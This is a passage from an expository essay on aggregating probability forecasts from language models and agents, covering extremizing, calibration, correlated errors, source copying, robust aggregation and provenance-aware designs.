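| Average, with log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |

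Averaging lowered the score by 0.0042, and the supervisor lowered it by another 0.0015. Scaling the average lowered it by 0.0064, more than those two reductions combined.

A model asked to merge the ten forecasts was less accurate than their average. Alur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models gave too much weight to outliers. A model asked to pick the best forecast did about as well as one chosen at random. The supervisor beat the average only when it could search, so its advantage probably came from new evidence rather than better judgment about the forecasts it already had.

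Even the supervisor that searches may add little once the system scales its forecasts. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1076 for both the scaled average and the complete system. On a harder set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, the complete system scored 0.1258, and a version without the supervisor scored 0.1242.

### Which reason explains the gain from scaling?

Alur and colleagues attribute the gain to underconfidence, and they quote two examples of reasoning in which o3 moves its estimate slightly toward 50%. One question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. o3 put the share of past months in which the index had risen at about 61%, started from 62%, and then went down to 60% because of election news and thin summer trading. The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later.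 o3 lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to cover "low-but-non-zero unknowns".

Both answers turned out to be yes, so higher probabilities would have scored better. But one outcome can't show that 0.60 was too low, because a claim correctly assigned 0.60 should come true more often than not. The visible shading is also small, since undoing it takes a factor of 1.21 for the bonds and 1.12 for the record, well short of √3.

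The bond question also shows a problem with using 0.5 as the starting point. Multiplying the log-odds of 0.60 by √3 raises the forecast to 0.67. But 0.60 is slightly below the historical base rate of 0.61, so the model's evidence did not point upwards. Extremizing away from that base rate would have lowered the forecast to 0.59.

The scores themselves are better evidence than the examples. For squared error there is an exact relation between a panel and its members, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use to explain why disagreement helps:

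error of the average = average error of the members − spread of their forecasts.

The spread is the mean squared distance of the members' forecasts from their average. For the ten o3 runs, it is about 0.1182 − 0.1140, or 0.0042. A second random draw of single runs scored 0.1199, which would make the spread 0.0059. A typical run therefore differed from the average by only 6 to 8 percentage points.

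That is too little disagreement to account for the gain from scaling. If each run is calibrated, the variance argument gives an extremizing factor, on the probability scale, of

1 + spread / variance of the average across questions.

For the two coin-watchers with separate flips, the spread is 0.0123 and the variance of their average is 0.0154, which gives the factor of 1.8 found earlier. Alur and colleagues don't publish the variance of their averages. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, their variance is 0.09 and the factor is between 1.05 and 1.07.

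The same argument limits how much the Brier score can improve. The best straight-line correction lowers it by the square of the spread divided by the variance, which is between 0.0002 and 0.0004 here. Even with a standard deviation of only 0.2, the improvement would be below 0.001. A curve might do slightly better, but scaling actually lowered the score by 0.0064.

So each of the ten runs was probably underconfident. This is also what one would expect, because runs that share a model and search tools may find different articles but don't differ enough for their separate evidence to justify a large extremizing factor.

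Scaling forecasts away from 50% helped most for those between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model overestimated unlikely events. Scaling would help with that mistake too, because it lowers every forecast below 50%, but a general tendency to overestimate would have made the scaled forecasts above 50% worse.

Underconfidence also means that √3 worked here for a reason unrelated to its derivation. Neyman and Roughgarden intended the factor for sources that are already calibrated. Alur and colleagues used it to avoid fitting a factor to the benchmark. A factor of 2.27 would have worked best on these questions.

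For comparison, the best factor for human superforecasters on the same benchmark was 1.72, fitted to the median of about eight forecasts per question. Eight people are likely to differ more in what they know than ten runs of one model, so if separate information were the main cause, the people should have needed the larger factor.

Scaling also affects whether the AI system or the superforecasters score better. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, slightly better than the system before scaling and slightly worse than the system after it, though the difference from the scaled system was small enough to be due to chance. Alur and colleagues point out that a fair comparison has to scale both, and the system scaled by √3 still scored better than the superforecasters scaled by 1.72.

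It is less clear how well the correction transfers. When Alur and colleagues learned the scaling from an older set of forecasting questions, the score on ForecastBench was 0.1104, so a little over half of the improvement remained. They also tried changing the prompt to remove the underconfidence, but this mostly failed.

### How much different models add

Models from different companies disagree with each other more than repeated runs of one model do. Much of the 0.77 error correlation that Spiro reports between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from subtracting the same outcome from every forecast, so it doesn't show that the models' forecasts are close. The difference between two models' errors avoids this problem because the outcome cancels, leaving the difference between their forecasts.

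Spiro's published scores, average errors and correlations are enough to calculate this difference. GPT-4o and Claude typically differed by about 25 percentage points, and Gemini differed from each of them by nearly 30. The spread of the three forecasts was about 0.026, roughly five times that of the ten o3 runs. By the relation above, the plain average of the three would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best single model, and 0.182 and 0.183 for the other two.

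This makes Spiro's description of the models as one oracle look too strong. But the models may disagree because of noise rather than separate knowledge, and noise is a reason to average forecasts rather than extremize them. The three models had no search tools. On 27% of the questions, all three were almost certain and right, which suggests that some models had seen the answers in training.

All three also overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging can't remove a bias they all share, and extremizing away from 50% makes it worse for forecasts above 50%. The constant added in full Platt scaling can correct it, because it moves every forecast in the same direction.

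Multiple-choice tests show more directly that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly from the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may be due to the questions. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers.

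Shared mistakes can also weaken a supervisor. In the same study, one model graded others against its own answers and overstated the accuracy of weaker ones because it counted shared mistakes as correct. A supervisor that runs on the same model as its agents could likewise overlook their errors, unless its searches turn up something new.

If a developer can run only a few forecasts per question, it may therefore be better to get some of them from a model whose reasoning differs from the others'. Aitchison and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They used four commercial or open models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and an open model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 ways of choosing five forecasts with at most three from any one model.

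The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The score runs from 0 for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect foresight. Removing Grok and choosing the best combination without it lowered the score by about 1.7 points, and removing the trained model lowered it by 0.6. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok was only third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts were less like the rest.

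These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They give no margins of error and treat the ranking of contributions as more reliable than their sizes. Their system also did its research in advance and put the results in fixed prompts, so repeated runs of one model could not find different facts. This would make extra runs look less useful than they are in a system like Alur and colleagues'.

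A prediction market can improve a forecast more than another language model can, and adding a weaker source sometimes helps but not always. On the 1,610 market questions, the AIA Forecaster, which did not see the market price, had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the price's 0.111. A weighted average, about one third forecaster and two thirds price, scored 0.106, better than either. On an easier set of 76 questions, the forecaster scored 0.075 and the price 0.097, and combining them gave 0.079, slightly worse than the forecaster alone.

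### Learning weights from past questions

Early work on panels of language models used simple averages or medians. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 tournament questions and could not distinguish the median's accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters. Newer studies estimate how much weight to give each model, which also shows whether the data favour extremizing.

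In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of weaker models that together did at least as well as the best model in their group. They used ForecastBench forecasts that 70 models made between July 2024 and June 2026, and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They learned each pair's weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The weights could not be negative, but they could add up to any amount.

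| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all 1,121 pairs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7% |
| Plain average of probabilities | 8 of 16 | 6% |
| Plain average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 5% |

Some of the 11 successes out of 16 were probably luck, because Peng and colleagues picked the winning pair by its test score, and the largest group had 136 possible pairs. A developer who picked a pair at random would have matched the best model at most 28% of the time. Larger panels did not help much. With learned weights on probabilities, panels of three weaker models succeeded in 12 groups, and panels of four or five succeeded in 11.

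The sum of the log-odds weights is the factor by which the combined forecast is extremized away from 50%. For the best pair in each of the 16 groups, the sum ranged from 0.76 to 1.58 and averaged 1.00. It was above 1 in nine groups and below 1 in seven. Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis in nine groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, where the weights should be more reliable. All nine sums were below 1, between 0.65 and 0.85.

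In the larger samples, the best log-odds pool moved the average towards 50%. The models could still have had separate information if they were overconfident. By the variance argument, the average of two calibrated forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 should be extremized by a factor of 1.11. The nine fitted factors average 0.77, which would give a slope b of 0.77/1.11, or 0.69, in the earlier formula. Each model's forecasts should then have been only about 70% as far from the base rate as they were, which is considerable overconfidence. This calculation is rough because the formula applies to probabilities and the weights apply to log-odds.

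With a slope of 0.69 and a base rate of 1/2, a model's forecast of 0.8 should have been about 0.71. Extremizing the combined forecast of several such models because they come from different companies would add to the overconfidence already in each forecast.

In nine of the 16 groups, the learned weights on the best pair's probabilities added up to between 0.66 and 0.80, which lowers every forecast. In one of these groups, the weights were 0.45 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 on Mistral Large, so two forecasts of 0.6 combine to 0.41, and two forecasts of 1 combine to 0.68. This makes sense if the models overestimate the chance of a yes, as Spiro's three did. The log-odds rule can't make the same correction because it has no added constant, so two forecasts above 0.5 always give a result above 0.5.

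This probably explains much of the advantage of weighting probabilities. In each of the five groups where pairs gained most, the weights added up to less than 0.8. In the other seven groups, which contain many of the newer models, the sums were between 0.99 and 1.06. The difference may be due to the questions as much as to the models, since Claude Opus 4.1 was in the best pair in groups of both kinds.

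Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the gains by applying full Platt scaling, with both slope and intercept, to each weaker model. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the group's best model, which was not recalibrated, in 7 of the 16 groups, nearly as many as the best log-odds pair did. It matched the best pair combined using learned weights on probabilities in only 2 groups. Combining models therefore seems to add something that recalibration doesn't, although the comparison favours pairs because there are many more pairs than single models to choose from.

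*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports a larger gain from learned weights. Fifteen models without search gave probabilities for questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Douven fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.313 |
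| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Difference between two models | 0.243 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Douven argues that the learned rules exploit differences in the models' errors. Nine of the 15 weights in the logistic regression were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the pooled probability. A model's own accuracy made almost no difference to its weight, but models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights. That correlation was 0.48, which is weak evidence with only 15 models.

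A simpler explanation is that the learned rules were less confident. Each individual model did worse than always answering 50%, and so did the average. The rule in the fifth row subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as log-odds. Since the difference lies between −1 and 1, the rule can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, and it gives exactly 50% whenever the two models agree. Much of its advantage over the average may come from these limits. Averaging log-odds did worse than averaging probabilities, which is also consistent with overconfidence, because averaging log-odds gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%.

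### Are current models too cautious or too confident?

The studies have conflicting results, and access to search seems to be part of the reason. The AIA Forecaster was underconfident on ForecastBench when it could search. Alur and colleagues also ran it on live prediction markets, where nobody could know the answers in advance. On the 64 markets that closed during the test, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Forecasting 50% on every market would have scored 0.25, and lower scores are better. The system apparently multiplied its log-odds by √3 in both cases, which, without search, would have made its confident mistakes worse.

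But search can't be the whole explanation, because the same system scored 0.123 on ForecastBench without it, only moderately worse than 0.114 with it. Many live market questions depend on recent news, and a model without search may give a confident answer based on a situation that has since changed. A factor that works well on slow-moving questions could make forecasts much worse on these news-dependent ones.

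The difference between Alur and colleagues' results and Peng and colleagues' is harder to explain, because both used ForecastBench. The studies differed in their models, the information those models could access, and the questions. Peng and colleagues included combination questions, such as whether it will rain in two cities, while Alur and colleagues left them out. Two events are less likely to happen together than either is alone, and a model that doesn't adjust enough for this will give probabilities that are too high. Neither study tested whether this explains the difference.

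For newer models, the evidence is closer to neutral. In the groups with the most models from late 2025 and early 2026, the log-odds weights of the best pairs mostly summed to between 1.02 and 1.10. In a group that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sum was 0.85. These values are all far below √3. But the best pairs often included small models, such as GPT-5 Nano, so the weights are weak evidence of how confident the strongest models were.

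None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so they don't settle whether those models are too cautious or too confident. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that language-model forecasters often have calibration problems and lists calibration under changing conditions among the needs for future work.

Using √3 without checking is risky. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to claims that come true 80% of the time. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 turns 0.8 into 0.92 and worsens the expected Brier score on those claims by 0.014. That loss is about twice the average improvement that Alur and colleagues got from scaling on ForecastBench.

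A developer can measure how much of a panel's extremizing factor comes from separate information by first recalibrating each model on its past forecasts, then fitting a new factor to the average of the recalibrated forecasts. If the new factor is close to 1, the models add little separate evidence, and the earlier gain from extremizing came from correcting individual models. If it is well above 1 on questions not used for fitting, the average was leaving out some of the models' combined information. The developer needs to refit both corrections after changing the model, giving it search or moving to a different kind of question.

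## Choosing a probability when the dependence is unknown

An assistant that finds two articles about a new claim usually has no past questions to fit a factor on, and often can't tell whether the second article copied the first. In Bara's example, the base rate is 1/2 and two agreeing reports are each right 70% of the time. The probability that they are right is 0.700 if one is a copy and 0.845 if they are independent. The assistant can estimate the probability of copying and apply Bayes' rule.

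### Putting a probability on copying

Suppose there is an even chance beforehand that the second report is a copy. A copy always agrees with the original. Independent reports agree 58% of the time, because both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. Agreement is therefore evidence of copying, and it raises the chance of copying to

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.58) = 0.633.

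The probability of the claim is the average of the two possible answers, weighted by these updated chances:

0.633 × 0.700 + 0.367 × 0.845 = 0.753.

An assistant that did not update the chance of copying would answer 0.772, which is slightly too high. If the reports had disagreed, neither could be a copy, and the probability would be 1/2.

| Chance of copying beforehand | Chance after the reports agree | Probability of the claim |
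|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.845 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.822 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.792 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.753 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.723 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.709 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 |

A rough estimate is good enough here, since doubling the chance of copying from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the answer by only 0.04.

As the number of reports grows, unanimity becomes stronger evidence of copying. Suppose there is an even chance that all the later reports copy the first, and otherwise all are independent. Three agreeing reports then give a probability of 0.761, five give 0.742 and ten give 0.708. The effective-number formula with a correlation of 0.5 would give 0.80 for five reports. It treats the correlation as known, so it doesn't account for how rarely five independent reports all agree.

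*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar effect. A laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. If the two origins are equally likely at first, the probability of British origin peaks at 0.95 after five positive results. It then falls to 0.90 after ten and 0.62 after twenty, because such a long run of positives suggests that the pot contains the additive. With more positives it approaches 1/2, whereas the probability for copied reports approaches 0.7, because a set of copies still contains one genuine report.

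A developer has to estimate the starting chance of copying separately. If they check 100 pairs of articles about the same events and find that 30 pairs share an origin, 0.3 is a reasonable starting point for similar articles. Details in the reports, especially shared mistakes, can then change that estimate a lot. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which two sources, each right 20% of the time, report the same value for an item with 50 possible false values. If the value is almost certainly false and a copier copies 80% of its values, the match is about 49 times as likely under copying as under independence. That would raise a 10% chance of copying to 84%.

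To use this clue, the assistant must know which values are false, which may be what it is trying to find out. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) proposes working in rounds: estimating which values are true, using them to estimate the sources' accuracy and dependence, then estimating the true values again. The method needs sources that report on many of the same items, so it suits databases better than two articles about one event.

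### Guarding against the worst correlation

Engineers who combine position estimates often avoid estimating the dependence at all. Two robots that rely on the same map may make related errors, and nobody may know how closely related. For such cases, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. For a single quantity estimated with error variances v₁ and v₂, the method chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and reports a variance v, where

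1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂.

If the errors were independent, the two precisions 1/v₁ and 1/v₂ would add. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of them, with weights that sum to one, so the combined precision is never higher than that of the better estimate. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. Assuming independence would reduce the combined variance to 1/2, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1, which is safe whatever the correlation.

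For a single quantity, covariance intersection can do no better than rely on the more precise estimate, but it can do better when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one robot's position estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other's has the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, compared with 0.9 if the estimates are treated as independent.

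Applying the same weighting to probabilities gives the logarithmic pool, whose weights also sum to one. Engineers call it Chernoff fusion, and *Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019) proves that it meets a weak definition of conservatism. It combines two reports of 0.7 into 0.7. But it can be too confident about a particular yes-or-no question. In the earlier example of two loan experts who had seen one loan in common, reports of 3/4 and 1/2 justified a probability of 0.60, but the logarithmic pool gives 0.63.

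Caution does the most harm when the sources are in fact independent. *State Estimation* (2026) calls covariance intersection pessimistic because it treats all the data as totally correlated. The average of ten independent estimates of variance 1 has a variance of 0.1, but the method still reports 1. The estimate may still be fine, because equal weights produce the same average either way, and only the stated uncertainty is too large. A probability is itself a statement of uncertainty, so too much caution makes the answer less accurate. Ten independent reports of 0.7 justify 0.9998, and answering 0.7 raises the expected Brier score by 0.09. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* calls the gap "the price of not knowing the correlation" and treats it as a reason to measure the correlation.

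Robust forecast aggregation also focuses on the worst case, but compares each rule with an ideal forecaster who has all the evidence and knows how it fits together. A rule's regret is its largest expected excess loss over that forecaster's, and the aim is to minimize it. As in Neyman and Roughgarden's coin-toss example, no rule has a useful guarantee without limits on how the evidence may fit together. Without such limits, always answering 1/2 has the smallest regret, 0.25 under the Brier score, as *Robust forecast aggregation* proved in 2018 and *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) found in its own framework.

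Modest assumptions about the dependence help a great deal. Suppose one of two forecasters knows everything the other knows and perhaps more, as when one agent reads an article and the other also reads its sources. *Robust forecast aggregation* gives a rule for this case with a regret of about 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for the plain average. The average does worst when one forecaster knows nothing and says 1/2 while the other knows the outcome, which leaves the average off by 1/4.

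The same work covers two forecasters with conditionally independent evidence and an unknown base rate. Its rule uses the average forecast as the base rate, then adds the evidence, and has a regret of 0.0260. For reports of 0.6 and 0.9, the assumed base rate is 0.75 and the answer is 0.82. For two reports of 0.7, the answer stays at 0.7, because both forecasters may simply be reporting the base rate. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute nearly optimal rules for any finite list of possible evidence structures. A developer who can't put a probability on copying may still be able to write such a list.

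### What each mistake costs

The penalty for overconfidence depends partly on the scoring rule. Five agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time justify a probability of 0.986 if they are independent, and 0.7 if four are copies of the fifth. The table shows how much worse four possible answers score, on average, than the correct probability.

| Answer | Brier, if copied | Brier, if independent | Logarithmic, if copied | Logarithmic, if independent |
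|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.294 |
| 0.742 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.239 |
| 0.843 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.120 |
| 0.986 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.674 | 0 |

Under the Brier score, answering 0.986 when the reports are copies is as bad as answering 0.7 when they are independent. The logarithmic score penalizes the mistaken 0.986 more than twice as much as the mistaken 0.7. If an assistant had to choose between these two answers, it should pick 0.986 when the probability of copying, given that the reports agree, is below a threshold. That threshold is 50% for the Brier score and 30% for the logarithmic score.

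An assistant that can give any number doesn't have to choose between 0.7 and 0.986. Both scores are proper, so if the chance of copying was even beforehand, the best answer is 0.742 under either score. For someone who has no estimate of that chance and wants to limit the worst loss, the safest answer depends on the score. It is 0.843 (halfway between 0.7 and 0.986) under the Brier score and 0.867 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score's heavy penalty applies to answers close to certainty, so it is a reason to avoid 0.986 but not to stay at 0.7.

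The stakes of a decision set the probability above which acting is worthwhile. If acting gains 1 when the claim is true and loses 4 when it is false, that threshold is 0.8. For two agreeing reports, this lies between the answers for copied and independent reports (0.700 and 0.845), so the right choice depends on how likely copying is. Acting is worthwhile only if the prior probability of copying was below 21%. If the loss is only 1, the threshold is 0.5 and acting is right whether or not the reports are independent. If the loss is 9, the threshold is 0.9 and waiting is right in both cases. It is therefore worth checking where the threshold falls before tracing the sources.

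The stakes should not change the probability itself. If an assistant lowers its estimate from 0.75 to 0.65 because a mistake would have serious consequences, it misleads a user who also applies a strict threshold, because that user then allows for the same risk twice.

A decision-maker can also choose the policy that does best under the worst possible correlation. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a health agency writing guidelines for a treatment that is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to one with flu. The two diseases are equally likely. Covid causes a cough in 90% of cases and a fever in 50%, while flu causes a cough in 50% and a fever in 90%. Nobody has studied how often the symptoms occur together. Treating everyone with a cough, regardless of fever, is worth an average of 8.5 per patient whatever the correlation.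 The paper proves that with two possible states and two actions, no policy guarantees more than using the best single source.

In this example, that caution sacrifices little value. If the symptoms were independent within each disease, the best policy would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, which would be worth 8.75. Under the worst correlation, that policy's value falls to 7.5. By choosing it over the cautious policy, the agency would risk losing 1 to gain 0.25.

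Using only one source is less attractive when there are more actions available. If the agency adds a second treatment, equally suited to flu, using the cough for both decisions guarantees 15, while using the cough for the Covid treatment and the fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17. When the dependence is unknown, a specialist source can be worth consulting on its own subject even if another source is better overall.

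### Passing evidence instead of conclusions

An agent that passes on only "70%" leaves out the base rate it started from, the strength of its evidence and where that evidence came from. The agent above it then has to guess all three. In some recent designs, agents pass these on.

In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each document separately, seeing the question but no other documents and no running forecast. It judges how strongly the document supports or opposes each answer and names the source of the document's facts. A fixed table converts the judgment into a likelihood. For example, on questions that can have several correct answers, strong support is a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A program keeps one document per source and adds the evidence to a base rate. The base rate comes from historical data or from a model call that sees no documents,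 so no document counts twice.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt containing all the same documents. The 347 questions covered both forecasts and facts that are hard to find online. LEAP raised accuracy for all five models, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. Its Brier score was better for three models and about the same or slightly worse for the other two.

A closer study used 60 of the questions and GPT-5.4-mini. Here, calibration error is the average gap between the probability of the favoured answer and how often that answer was right. The Brier score averages over all the answer options, so it can't be compared with the scores in earlier sections.

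| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all documents | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Linear pool | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without its base rate | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP counting every document | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Only about 15% of the documents repeated a source, but counting them nearly doubled the calibration error. Leaving out the base rate made the results even worse. The average of two single-prompt forecasts that had the same base rate and used about as many tokens scored 0.250, so extra computing doesn't explain LEAP's advantage.

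Chen and colleagues also tried multiplying all the evidence by 0.5 and by 2, which raised the Brier score to 0.217 and 0.214. Once LEAP had added up the evidence and removed repeats, further extremizing made its forecasts worse. But the test had only 60 questions, so the best factor could easily be somewhat above or below 1.

LEAP's formula assumes that the documents it keeps are conditionally independent, which may fail if two documents share an unstated origin. Shao and colleagues' experiments showed that keeping one document per source can also discard evidence. When Chen and colleagues kept only one document per website, calibration error fell slightly to 0.080, but the Brier score rose to 0.214.

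*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes that each reader pass on a conclusion, a reliability grade, a reason and the source's origin. A formula then adds the log likelihood ratios, counting silence as evidence. Suppose a source reports a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the base rate is 20%. If two of three sources report the claim, its probability is 0.39. If two of six do, its probability is 0.001. Silence counts only for sources that the system consulted about the claim, not for pages that a search never returned.

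Wu's formula is exact only if the sources are conditionally independent and their error rates are known. For n sources with a common origin, Wu divides each one's evidence by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which gives the group the same total as the effective-number formula. Wu calls this a heuristic and has not tested it. The published results don't test the formula either, because they come from a running system that counts weighted votes instead. The system identified why business deals ended as they did. When it read the sources separately, 82% of the reasons it gave were correct, compared with 65% for a single prompt, but it found only 46% of the correct reasons, compared with 61%. The test covered 33 cases, too few to establish a difference.

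Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to use provenance themselves. They used made-up cases with information on whether a report contained a new observation or relayed an old one. The training penalized a model for changing its answer after a relay, and for letting the number of earlier relays affect how it responded to new evidence.

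After eight relays of one observation, models with ordinary training on the same cases had moved by 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to about 0.74. Models with the new training moved by only 0.09 and 0.12. Their errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% and 44%, so they hadn't just learned to ignore reports. The relays quoted the model's own earlier scores, so the test resembles a conversation in which a user repeats the assistant's answer to it.

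Huang and colleagues assume that the stated origins are correct and that different observations are independent once the truth and each source's reliability are fixed. Since the reliability is uncertain, a second observation from the same source is slightly weaker evidence than one from a new source. For sources with a record of seven correct reports and three wrong ones, two agreeing observations have a likelihood ratio of 3.6 in their model if they come from the same source and 4 if they come from different sources. At a base rate of 1/2, these ratios give probabilities of 0.78 and 0.80.

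### Correcting the same forecast twice

Systems with several layers of agents can repeat a correction without anyone noticing. Suppose sub-agents send probabilities to team leaders, who send theirs to a lead agent. The team leaders and the lead agent each average the log-odds they receive and multiply the result by √3, as Alur and colleagues' system does once. Together, the two corrections multiply the log-odds by 3. If every sub-agent gives 0.7, the team leaders give 0.81 and the lead agent gives 0.93. A third correcting layer would raise the probability to 0.99.

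If the sub-agents were underconfident by a factor of √3, the team leaders' 0.81 was already right. But a factor of 3 can also be too small, since nine sub-agents in three teams of three would justify a factor of 9 if their evidence were entirely separate. A second correction is right only if the teams have separate evidence from each other, which the first correction did not account for.

A developer can avoid this by leaving the lower layers' forecasts uncorrected and correcting only the final answer, with a factor fitted to the whole system's output. Each forecast could also include a note of any correction already applied.

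A lead agent combining reports from several teams should also count the base rate only once. In the earlier example with a base rate of 10%, two independent reports of 30% combined to 62%. Suppose two teams each reach 62% this way from separate evidence. If the lead agent multiplies their odds as if the base rate were 1/2, it gets 73%, whereas counting the 10% base rate once gives 96%.

### What to tell the user besides the number

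A user who sees only "75%" can't tell what it depends on. For the two agreeing reports, an assistant could say that the claim is about 75% likely, that it couldn't establish whether the second report relied on the first, and that the probability would be 70% if so and 84% if not. The last two figures also help the user decide whether to check. Checking would improve the expected Brier score by only about 0.005, which is rarely worth much effort unless the user's threshold for acting lies between 70% and 84%.

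The number of separate origins is more informative than the number of documents. A user told "six sources agree" may count the same evidence more than once, but one told "six articles, which appear to come from two investigations" can check whether the articles share origins.

The same probability can also reflect different evidence. Wu distinguishes uncertainty about a single ambiguous source from uncertainty caused by conflict between plausible sources. An assistant might answer 50% because it found nothing useful, in which case another search may help, or because two strong reports contradict each other, in which case the user may want to read both.

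LEAP can measure each document's contribution by removing it and recalculating the probability. In one question about identifying a cathedral, LEAP gave the correct answer a probability of 0.54, while the single prompt gave a wrong answer 0.85. A document about grave slabs had raised the correct answer's probability by 0.25, and a search result about a different cathedral had lowered it by the same amount. LEAP calculates these contributions on the assumption that the documents are independent, so they can't show whether two documents share an unnamed source. To judge whether the documents should count separately, the user needs to see each document's origin next to its contribution.
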